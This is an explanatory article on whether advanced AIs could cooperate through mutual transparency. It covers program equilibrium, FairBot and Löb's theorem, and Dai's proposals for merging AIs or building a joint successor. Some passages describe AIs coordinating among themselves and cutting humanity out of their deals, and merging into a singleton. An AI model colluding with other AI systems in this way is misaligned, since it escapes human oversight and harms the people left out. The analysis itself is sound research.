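# Mutual transparency as a route to cooperation between advanced AI systems

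## The claim and the cooperation failures it is meant to solve

Mutual transparency means that each agent can inspect what determines the other's choices, and both know this. People never quite reach it, and instead judge one another by words, faces and past conduct, and back their promises with contracts and courts. Since about 2008, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that advanced AI systems could do better, because an AI is software that it or its owner can copy and hand over for inspection. Two AIs could show each other their code, or they could merge by handing their resources to one agent that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. These writers argue that either approach would let AIs avoid many of the failures of cooperation that trouble people.

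The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an early version of the claim in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to an internet mailing list that compared two AIs that want to work together with two companies in the same position. Companies that trade pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss deals because one side knows something the other does not. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs but must pay to manage people whose interests differ from the owners'. Dai thought that AIs could merge without that lasting cost. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) makes the broader claim that AIs will probably coordinate more easily than people can, and on a larger scale. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, goes further and suggests that AIs might read each other's code and internal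 states so well that deception becomes nearly impossible.

The question matters because some writers hope that rivalry among AIs will keep people safe. The novelist David Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, wants diverse AIs to hold each other accountable. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a population of mostly benign AIs could contain a rogue one, provided attack is no easier than defence. But that rivalry may not protect people if AIs can cooperate with each other far better than with people. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, expects that twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) would make deals with one another that leave humanity out.

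### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of failed cooperation, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In each round, each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice, and scores as follows.

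| A player's points | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| for cooperating | 3 | 0 |
| for defecting | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 5 points and cooperating brings 3. If the other player defects, defecting brings 1 point and cooperating brings none. Defecting scores higher in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperating. A player who cares only about points will therefore defect without needing to guess what the other will do. When both players reason this way, they get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 3 points each that joint cooperation brings. Joint defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome from which neither player gains by changing their own move alone.

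For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so learning what the other player wants makes no difference. Seeing the other player's move makes no difference either. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* describes a version with the same payoffs in which each player lays a card face down before a banker, and notes that turning a card over does not change the analysis. A player who sees that the other has played "cooperate" still gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating.

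Mutual transparency lets each player see the rule by which the other will choose, before either has chosen. The case for defection compares a player's two options while holding the other's move fixed, which is reasonable when the players cannot see each other's rules. But a player's rule can make cooperation depend on the other player's rule. Against such a player, switching from cooperation to defection may switch the other's move too, and the choice is then between 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) takes programs that read each other's code as the simplest case of cooperation between AIs, which game theorists have formalized as program equilibrium.

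### Three ways in which people fail to cooperate

Dai's list of the costs of trade contains three separate problems: promises that nobody can enforce, private information, and disagreement over how to split the gains. Solving one may not help with the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of an unenforceable promise. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the color of the other's cap. Both would rather have two caps than one. If they live in different towns and can trade only by post, each does better to keep their own cap whether or not the other's arrives. Neither is hiding anything, and they agree on the terms of the trade. But neither can make a credible commitment, which is a promise that the other has good reason to believe will be kept.

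People usually supply one through courts, deposits, or the prospect of meeting again. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) illustrates the limits of the last of these with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers mutual peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to hold fire, and the prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is shot in the back can't retaliate later. The same problem can arise over money. Suppose two sides dispute $100, fighting costs each of them $20, and whoever attacks first wins four times in five. A surprise attack is then worth $60 to either side ($80 on average, less the $20). Both would gain by sharing the money peacefully, but no division of $100 gives each side the $60 needed to keep it from attacking. People ordinarily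 solve this problem with law. Dai doubts that AIs would do the same, because AIs that can merge would have no reason to keep the peace among themselves by law, let alone by the laws that protect people.

Private information can cause a fight even when striking first brings no advantage. In the same example, $100 is at stake and fighting costs each side $20. If both sides put their chances of winning at one in two, each expects to gain $30 from fighting, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both. If each side is certain of winning, each expects to gain $80, and no split of the $100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information could not both be certain of winning, so the disagreement must come from something that one side knows and does not or cannot share.

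His example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. At the council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. He had grounds for this estimate because Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. Japan had repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia, confident in its strength, had conceded nothing of substance. Japan could not simply explain how strong it was, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe the claim, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent it.

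Ten years later, Russia could not make itself believed. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had written that there was bound to be some "blustering" from St Petersburg. The warning was true, but Russia would have used the same words if it had been bluffing, so Germany could learn almost nothing from them.

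The third kind of failure occurs when all the parties can see the gains from cooperating but disagree over how to divide them. Mackerel fishing in the North-East Atlantic is a current example. Scientific advisers recommended a catch of no more than 174,357 tonnes for 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* reports that in December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on 299,010 tonnes, 72% more. According to the UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations*, the UK took 30.55% of that total, Norway 26.40%, the Faroe Islands 12.00% and Iceland 10.50%. Together these shares come to 79.45%, and World Fishing reports that the remainder is too small to cover what the European Union considers its share. The EU, which was not a party to the deal, set a provisional quota for the first half of the year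 in line with the scientific advice, according to the European Commission's *Fisheries ministers agree fishing opportunities* (2025). All the parties had the same scientific advice. Enforcement is also part of the problem, since no authority can impose a total on all of them, but a court would still need to know what shares to enforce.

These problems overlap. Fearon considered one further cause of war, a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne with two claimants. Powell (2006) replied that these cases are commitment problems. The claimants could avoid a war by tossing a coin for the throne, but it is hard to get the loser to accept the result. If Powell is right, a way to enforce promises would also settle some disputes that seem to be only about division, though it would not determine what share each mackerel fleet should have.

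### Code that people can read and weights that they cannot

Much of the argument about AI cooperation uses the language of utility functions, which are rules that score outcomes by how much an agent prefers them. The table above is a small example, giving a player's score for each of the game's four outcomes. Some early writers pictured an advanced AI as a program with a utility function written into it, which another AI could look up. Jonathan Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, thinks it increasingly plausible that AIs will have no explicit utility function.

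Source code is the written program that determines what software does. For example, a program for playing many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma might consist of two instructions: cooperate in the first round, and in every later round copy the other player's last move. Anyone who reads them knows what the program will do against any opponent. Large programs are much harder to follow, but a programmer wrote each line for a purpose, and a patient reader can go through the lines one at a time and ask what each is for.

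Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the answer on. The weights start out more or less random, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to improve the network's outputs on its training examples. A large network has billions of weights. Its source code specifies only the layers and the arithmetic, so a network that keeps its promises and one that breaks them could have identical code and differ only in their weights.

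Anyone who has the file can look up a particular weight and find, say, 0.0173, but the number means nothing by itself because its effect depends on the billions of others. They can also run the network on a given input and see the output. However, no single line in the file determines whether the network will cooperate. Levine writes that even the engineers who design such a system often cannot follow its thinking, except by reading the text it produces while working through a problem. Paulson compares AIs that coordinate by reading each other's code to people who coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans, and says that such coordination would require much better interpretability, the research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

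People cannot read weights, but a more capable AI might be able to. Yudkowsky holds both that humans have no idea what goes on inside these "giant inscrutable matrices" and that sufficiently advanced AIs will coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, even if they can only assign probabilities to what that code is. These beliefs are consistent, but the second requires AIs to be able to interpret each other's weights, which takes more than having a copy of them.

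### The claim as five premises

The claim that transparency will make AIs far better at cooperating than people are depends on five premises.

1. An AI can disclose what determines its choices. For a program written by hand, this may mean no more than handing over the source code. For a neural network it means the weights, along with anything else that shapes what the system does, such as its instructions, its stored memories and the software around it.

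2. The other side can check that the disclosure is real. A file that arrives over the internet may not be the program that the sender is actually running. Japan had a version of this problem in 1904, when it had no way to prove what it knew about its own army.

3. The other side can work out from the disclosure what the AI will do. This has to cover the situations in which an agreement comes under strain, and those may be unlike anything the AI has met before.

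4. That knowledge is enough to reach good agreements and to keep them. Two AIs might understand each other perfectly and still each hold out for the larger share. And an AI that discloses its weights today may have different ones after its next round of training.

5. All this is much cheaper for AIs than the nearest equivalent is for people. Levine names contracts, treaties and audits as the costlier devices by which people make their commitments credible. They are slow and imperfect, but a great deal of human cooperation already rests on them.

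If premises 1 to 3 hold, they largely solve the problem of private information, although disclosure could still be dangerous for a side whose strength depends on a secret plan. Solving the problem of unenforceable promises also requires premise 4, because the rule an AI discloses can take the place of a court only if the AI keeps following it. Premise 5 could fail even if the other four were true. If inspecting an AI cost as much as auditing a company, or if people could use the same methods to make agreements with AIs, AIs might cooperate very well but have no special advantage in cooperating with each other.

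How hard the premises are to meet also depends on the kind of software. Short programs written by hand come closest to meeting the first three, and the earliest formal results about cooperation through transparency were about such programs.

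## The case from source code that can be read

In a program game, sometimes called an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the text of the other player's program as input and then chooses a move. A program for the prisoner's dilemma might ignore its input and always defect, or it might examine the other program's text and choose its move based on what it finds.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves, so no player gains by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined the term in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), but van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in *Program equilibrium* (2011), credit the idea to Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that a program is both a list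 of instructions and a file that other programs can read and compare with other files.

### Programs that cooperate only with their copies

Programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in a single round. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. (A program can access its own text through a standard technique called quining.) The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points.

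If one player submits a different program, the texts no longer match, so the copy-matching program defects. Against a defector, the player who switched gets at most 1 point instead of 3, whatever the new program does. Neither player gains by switching, so the two copies form a program equilibrium.

Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a player whose opponent has submitted "always defect" can get no more than 1 point with any program. Readable code adds cooperative equilibria without removing this one. Tennenholtz showed that it adds a great many, which leaves open how the players would settle on one of them.

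Copy-matching is fragile because it depends on the exact text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a single added comment breaks it. A comment is a note for human readers that the computer skips, so adding one doesn't change what the program does. But the texts now differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point instead of 3. The same happens if one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python.

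*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could give each program a list of acceptable partners, but then the programmer, rather than the program, has to work out in advance who belongs on the list.

A better program would respond to what the other program does, however that program is written. It could find out by running the other program. But if the other program does the same, each simulation contains another simulation, and the process never ends unless one of the programs sometimes acts without simulating.

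### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it.

"Prove" here means to derive a statement in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms and rules for reasoning about whole numbers. A program's text can be written as a very long number, and running the program is a series of calculations on numbers. "This program cooperates when it receives FairBot's text" is therefore a statement of arithmetic, and it may have a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line.

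FairBot is unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. It cooperates only if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent will cooperate, and the opponent then does, provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this is much harder to see. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches for a proof must fail and both programs must defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two FairBots would do if each stopped searching at some point. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95% wrongly guessed that the programs would defect.

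The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "Peano arithmetic contains a proof of P", which is itself a statement of arithmetic, and write PA ⊢ P when such a proof really exists. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. This is strange because the quoted statement sounds harmless, yet arithmetic can prove it only when it can also prove P itself. For example, when P is the false statement 0 = 1, proving the quoted statement would in effect prove that arithmetic contains no contradictions. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic would then also prove 0 = 1. Levine notes that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

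To apply the theorem, call the two programs FairBot 1 and FairBot 2. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2", and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if B has a proof, and FairBot 2 cooperates if A has a proof. Anyone can see this from the code, and arithmetic can prove it: □B → A, and □A → B.
2. Suppose there were a proof of "A and B". One more line would turn it into a proof of A, or into a proof of B. Arithmetic can prove this as well: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
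3. Putting these together, if "A and B" has a proof, then B has a proof, so FairBot 1 cooperates, and A has a proof, so FairBot 2 cooperates. Arithmetic therefore proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. This is the condition of Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of P. So arithmetic proves "A and B".
5. The proof exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev, who first proved it in an unpublished draft.

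Löb's own proof shows how the argument escapes the endless regress, by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then P", which Gödel's methods make it possible to write in arithmetic. Suppose that S has a proof. Checking that proof line by line yields a second proof, that S has a proof. Together, the two proofs give a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P has a proof, then P is true. So if S has a proof, then P. This conditional is S itself, so the argument has proved S. Hence S has a proof, and P follows.

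The same argument does not establish mutual defection, though that outcome may look just as self-consistent as mutual cooperation. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that both defect therefore implies that both defect only if there is no proof that they cooperate. Assuming there is no such proof amounts to assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic cannot prove.

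The results for FairBot against three opponents are as follows.

| FairBot's opponent | FairBot's move | Opponent's move | Points for FairBot | Points for opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always cooperates | cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A program that always defects | defect | defect | 1 | 1 |

Two FairBots form a program equilibrium because no program can get more than 3 points against FairBot. An opponent could get 5 only by defecting while FairBot cooperates, which never happens.

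The five steps don't require the two programs to have the same text, so a FairBot in C++ will cooperate with a FairBot in Python. The two can also use different axioms, as long as both can prove everything that some suitable common system can prove. In *AI cooperation in practice*, a page on the LessWrong forum's wiki, Cousin it gives a twelve-step argument of the same kind for two programs with different proof systems, where each program cooperates if it can prove that both will make the same move.

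One objection is that once FairBot has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, it could defect and get 5 points instead of 3. Critch imagines the two programs running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same time, so that neither answer can affect the other and defecting appears to carry no risk. He replies that no program can get 5 points from FairBot in this way. A program with an extra instruction to defect at the end is a different program, and FairBot would have found no proof that it cooperates. The decision that matters is which program to submit, and the best result any program can get against FairBot is 3. But Barasz and colleagues note that Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s analysed players that read each other's programs, still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

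### PrudentBot

The middle row of the table shows a weakness in FairBot. Against a program that always cooperates, it gets 3 points when it could safely have had 5. Barasz and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat every opponent as if it were a person, even if doing so may seem decent. Their example is someone with a cold deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so with suitable payoffs it is a player that always cooperates. Nobody feels obliged to repay it by going out and infecting their friends, and the virus would have done the same whatever its host did.

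Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. The added condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation depends on whom it is facing. A program that always cooperates fails the test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5 points. FairBot and PrudentBot itself both pass, and Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot cooperates with both and is unexploitable.

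PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger system than Peano arithmetic to check the added condition. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that such a program cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove about itself. PrudentBot therefore adds that consistency as an axiom for this test. If it used plain Peano arithmetic for both tests, it could no longer cooperate with another PrudentBot.

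Barasz and colleagues consider a broad class of programs that decide only by what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour. Within that class, any program that looks only at how the opponent treats it, and that provably cooperates with FairBot, will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates. To defect against unconditional cooperators while still provably cooperating with FairBot, a program in this class must also look at how the opponent treats a third party.

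No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best one to submit against every opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with an unconditional defector, so it penalizes PrudentBot's caution. They do not expect anyone to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal argument for ignoring such opponents.

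### Programs with a limited search

Nobody could run FairBot as described so far, because against an opponent that always defects it would search forever for a proof that does not exist. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem by treating their agents as formulas of logic, whose behaviour depends only on whether a proof exists. They state that versions with a suitable limit on proof length would behave the same way, but they do not work this out.

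Critch wrote a version of FairBot that tries every possible proof of up to k characters, cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. If k is too small, it defects against everyone. With k = 10, for example, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because proving that this program cooperates takes more than ten characters.

For two such FairBots to cooperate, everything in Löb's argument has to fit within the limit. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let P(k) be the statement that two FairBots with limit k cooperate. In the form needed here, Critch's theorem is that if □ₖP(k) → P(k) is provable in arithmetic for all k at once, then P(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. FairBots meet this condition because they cooperate whenever there is a proof of cooperation within the limit. So two FairBots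 cooperate whenever k is large enough.

A larger limit helps because one general proof covers every k, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing in that number. Even large numbers are short to write, and a billion takes only ten digits. As k grows, the room available for the proof therefore grows far faster than the proof itself.

This reasoning depends on an assumption about one step of Löb's proof, in which checking a proof of S yields a second proof, that S has a proof. The second proof describes the first, so it may be longer. If its length grew too fast, it might never fit within the limit, however large k became. Critch thought it reasonable to expect that in a well-designed proof system the second proof would grow only in proportion to the first, so that a proof twice as long would take about twice as many characters to check. Critch and colleagues later made this an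 explicit assumption.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since removed the assumption for one fully specified system. They prove that the length of the second proof is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the first. This guarantee is much weaker than proportional growth, but it is enough, because the sixteenth power of the number of digits in k is smaller than k once k is large. They formalized the whole theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. AI agents wrote most of those lines, and Lean verified every theorem.

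"Large enough" could still be very large. The number k has about log₂ k binary digits, and the sixteenth power of that digit count falls below k only when k passes roughly 3 × 10³². Real proofs may need far less than this upper bound. But Duclaux and colleagues show only that a threshold exists, and Levine lists finding an explicit one among his open problems for mathematicians.

Finding a proof can also take a long time. Critch and colleagues have their programs try strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. They note that the theorem holds whatever the order. If the programmers put the right proof first, both programs find it in a fraction of a second and cooperate. Checking a proof is easy even when finding one is infeasible, so players who wanted to cooperate could supply the proof along with the code. Duclaux and colleagues call the full search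 computationally impractical, and they prove what the programs would do instead of running them.

Critch's result covers many more programs than FairBot. It applies to any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof, within their length limits, that the other will cooperate, as long as each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. The two limits can differ, provided both are above the threshold.

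PrudentBot has been harder to adapt because it has to prove that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, which means proving that FairBot's search fails. Nobody knows whether it takes more than k characters to prove that no proof of up to k characters exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that a PrudentBot with the same limit on both of its searches cooperates with FairBot and with itself if the required proofs fit within that limit, and defects against both if they do not. The 2014 remark that limited versions behave in the same way is therefore established for FairBot but still unresolved for a PrudentBot with a single limit.

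### What the theorems establish and what they take for granted

The theorems show that rational players who can read each other's programs need not defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot's code works like a conditional promise, but it needs no court to enforce it and no later round in which to punish cheating. Bill and Rose could not safely exchange their caps by post, but if each could send a program that controlled the parcel, they could trade without either risking the loss of a cap for nothing.

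Barasz and colleagues say their results do not yet imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up.

In a program game, the rules guarantee that each program reads the code its opponent is actually running. Without that guarantee, FairBot is no longer unexploitable. A player could send FairBot's code and run "always defect". The FairBot on the other side would correctly prove that the code it had received would cooperate, so it would cooperate too and get 0 points, while the cheat got 5.

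The code must also allow short proofs about what it will do. FairBot defects against any program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse within its limit, even if that program would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, since it rewards programmers for making cooperation easy to verify. But this doesn't help someone who cannot write such code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. This limit matters less than it may seem, because FairBot only needs to analyse the programs it is meant to cooperate with and can safely defect against the rest.

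Programs can cooperate without a proof that cooperation is certain. Critch and colleagues also analyse a program that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. Each program still needs a proof about the probability, and a well-supported estimate is not enough.

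Finally, the designs must be compatible. A copy-matching program and a FairBot defect against each other, although each cooperates with its own kind. A program that Critch and colleagues call CUPOD cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, whereas FairBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Surprisingly, two CUPODs with large enough limits defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now leads to a proof of mutual defection rather than mutual cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues prove that CUPOD cooperates against FairBot while FairBot defects, which gives FairBot 5 points and CUPOD none.

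Some evidence suggests that cooperative designs would spread if players copied whatever did well. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program, including FairBot, CUPOD and the unconditional cooperator and defector. Programs met at random, and each kind became more common when it scored above the average. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. In some runs only FairBot survived, but in most it coexisted with unconditional cooperators and a program that simulates its opponent. When the researchers added two more kinds, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The result depends on which programs the researchers included, and all the programs were short and had each other's exact code.

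Designers would also need to know what their own programs will do, which is difficult even for experts. Critch and colleagues set their readers an exercise, marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect" and otherwise cooperates. Their answer was that it cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved that, with a large enough proof-search limit, it defects against everyone. In logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a proof that the program will defect also proves the statement it is looking for. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and by Löb's theorem one exists.

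## The case from merging goals or building a joint successor

FairBot is safe only if the program it reads is the one its opponent is running. Two AIs that cannot be sure of this can instead build a new AI together. In the merger Dai proposed in 2008, the new AI tries to maximize a weighted average of the two original utility functions.

### What a merger saves

Merged companies must keep supervising people whose interests differ from the owners'. Dai thought that merged AIs would not need this ongoing supervision, because the two original AIs would have to check only once, during construction, that the new one will pursue the agreed goals.

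Shared goals would also remove much of the problem of private information. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, gives the example of a monopolist. If the monopolist knew what the product was worth to each buyer, it could charge each one a penny less than that, and every worthwhile sale would go through. But buyers won't reveal the figure, because the monopolist would use it to charge them more. So the monopolist sets a price that some buyers refuse, and worthwhile sales are lost. Copies of a single AI have the same values, so they could ask each other and expect honest answers. The same should hold for the parts of a merged AI.

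In the discussion below that post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that, in his own experience of large companies, he had wanted what the company wanted, but its plans were too large and complex to understand easily. If an AI's parts all shared one goal, they would still have to communicate such plans to each other. Shah later came to think that conflicts of interest were the larger obstacle to coordination. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly.

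The whole advantage of this approach depends on the check made during construction. Dai remarked in passing that this seems much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, but he did not explain why. The likely reasons are practical. An existing AI partly controls what an inspector sees, so it could hand over a false file or hide some of its hardware. Two AIs that build a machine together can choose a design that is easy to check, watch every part go in, and load a program that both have already read. Neither has to find out what the other is really like, because the new AI will replace them both.

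By watching the construction, the builders can learn which program the new AI runs, but they still have to work out what it will do. In 2008 Dai was thinking of goals that one could write down as a utility function, and he addressed neural networks only later.

If merging beats trading for any two AIs, it should also beat trading for the larger AIs that result. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, which he called a singleton. Minds that could not merge but could rewrite themselves might get the same benefit by all adopting one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that each had done so. Dai noted that this process might stop when two groups remained, because there would be no third party left to check them.

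### Building the successor together

In 2009 Dai found a way to do without the third party. Tim Freeman, who also contributed to the mailing list where Dai first published the idea, had proposed a procedure for one AI to prove to another that it runs a particular program.

1. A agrees to let a new machine, A′, replace it.
2. A and B monitor the manufacture of A′ together, and both see that it runs the program in question.
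3. A gives all its resources to A′ and shuts down.

B then knows which program controls everything A used to control. It no longer matters what A's code was, or whether A was ever honest about it.

Dai's version needs only a small change. A and B first agree on a program for A′, and at the end B also hands over its resources and shuts down. Both procedures rely on a technology he called "secure joint construction".

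The handover looks dangerous because, once A′ exists, B might wait for A to give up its resources and then keep its own. Dai's answer was a fallback rule, which the two AIs write into the program of A′. If only one of them hands over its resources, A′ acts exactly as that AI would have acted. A′ carries out the cooperative plan only if both have handed over their resources.

Suppose A and B face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and each would defect on its own. With the fallback rule, they score as follows.

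| Points for A and B | B hands over | B keeps its resources |
|---|---|---|
| A hands over | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| A keeps its resources | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If B keeps its resources, A gets 1 point either way. If B hands its resources over, A gets 3 points by doing the same and 1 by keeping its own. So A never loses by handing over its resources, and nor does B. Neither can get 5 points any more, because A′ never cooperates with an AI that has kept its resources.

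This solution has demanding conditions. To act exactly as A would have acted, A′ must contain A's goals and whatever knowledge and skills A relies on, and B will see them being put in. A′ must also be able to tell whether each side has handed over everything. The construction process guarantees only what is inside A′, so it would not expose B if B secretly kept a tenth of its resources. Gradual transfers might limit the damage, but some assets, such as a legal privilege, cannot be handed over in parts. Both AIs must also be willing to shut down. Dai acknowledged that he was assuming that the necessary technology would exist.

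### Why merging and reading code allow the same agreements

Dai conjectured in 2009 that AIs able to merge securely could make exactly the same agreements as AIs that know each other's source code. He argued that AIs that knew each other's code would probably all rewrite themselves to follow the same decision procedure. They would then in effect be a single machine spread over several places. He preferred to picture one central machine because it avoids engineering questions, such as how the scattered parts would recognize each other.

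Others in the discussion formalized the conjecture by comparing two games. One is the program game of the previous section. In the other, which represents merging, each player submits a joint plan that assigns a move to everyone, along with a fallback move for itself. If the plans match, a joint machine carries them out. Otherwise, each player's fallback move is played.

The result depends on each player's security level, which is the most a player can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 point, because a player who defects always gets at least that much. An agreement can be an equilibrium of the merging game if and only if it gives every player at least their security level. The plan "both cooperate", with defection as the fallback, is an equilibrium for the same reason that two copy-matching programs are. But a plan under which A defects and B cooperates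 would give B nothing, so B would do better to submit a different plan and defect.

Program games support the same agreements, because copy-matching programs can carry out any joint plan when they meet their copies and can punish anyone else. The only difficulty arises when an agreement calls for a coin toss, for example to decide which player defects and gets 5 points while the other cooperates and gets none. A joint machine can toss the coin itself, but two separate programs need a way to get the same result that neither player can rig.

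In one method, each player puts a randomly chosen whole number in its program. The programs add the two numbers, and the outcome depends on whether the total is odd or even. If one player's number is equally likely to be odd or even, so is the total, whatever the other player picks. However, a player who saw the other's number before choosing could decide the outcome, so the players must exchange programs simultaneously or use encryption.

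Dai described both approaches as ways to enforce agreements without a court, and said he was not trying to eliminate bargaining. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and many lotteries that favour one side all meet the security-level condition. The proof establishes which agreements would hold once made, but not that the two approaches are equally practical. If Dai is right about construction, merging could work between AIs that can't reliably inspect each other.

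### Adding up two sets of goals

The weighted average in Dai's proposal has a basis in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in work on how a society should weigh the interests of its members. Suppose that two AIs and their successor all rank gambles by expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose also that they agree on the probabilities, and that the successor is indifferent between two gambles whenever both original AIs are. Then, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice, the successor's utility function must have the form

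U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the original utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. If the successor also prefers whatever both originals prefer, neither weight needs to be negative.

The weights have no meaning until the two AIs fix a scale for each utility function. Multiplying all of an AI's utilities by ten doesn't change its own choices, but it gives its goals ten times the influence on the sum.

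For example, suppose a successor could choose among three options, and that each AI would get 4 if they did not merge.

| Option | First AI gets | Second AI gets | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Z | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor chooses Z. Both AIs get 7 instead of 4, so both agree to merge. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it would choose X and the second AI would get nothing, so the second AI refuses to merge and both are left with 4. The successor chooses Z whenever the first AI's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, so in this case the AIs don't have to agree on an exact figure. How they should choose weights in general is a harder problem.

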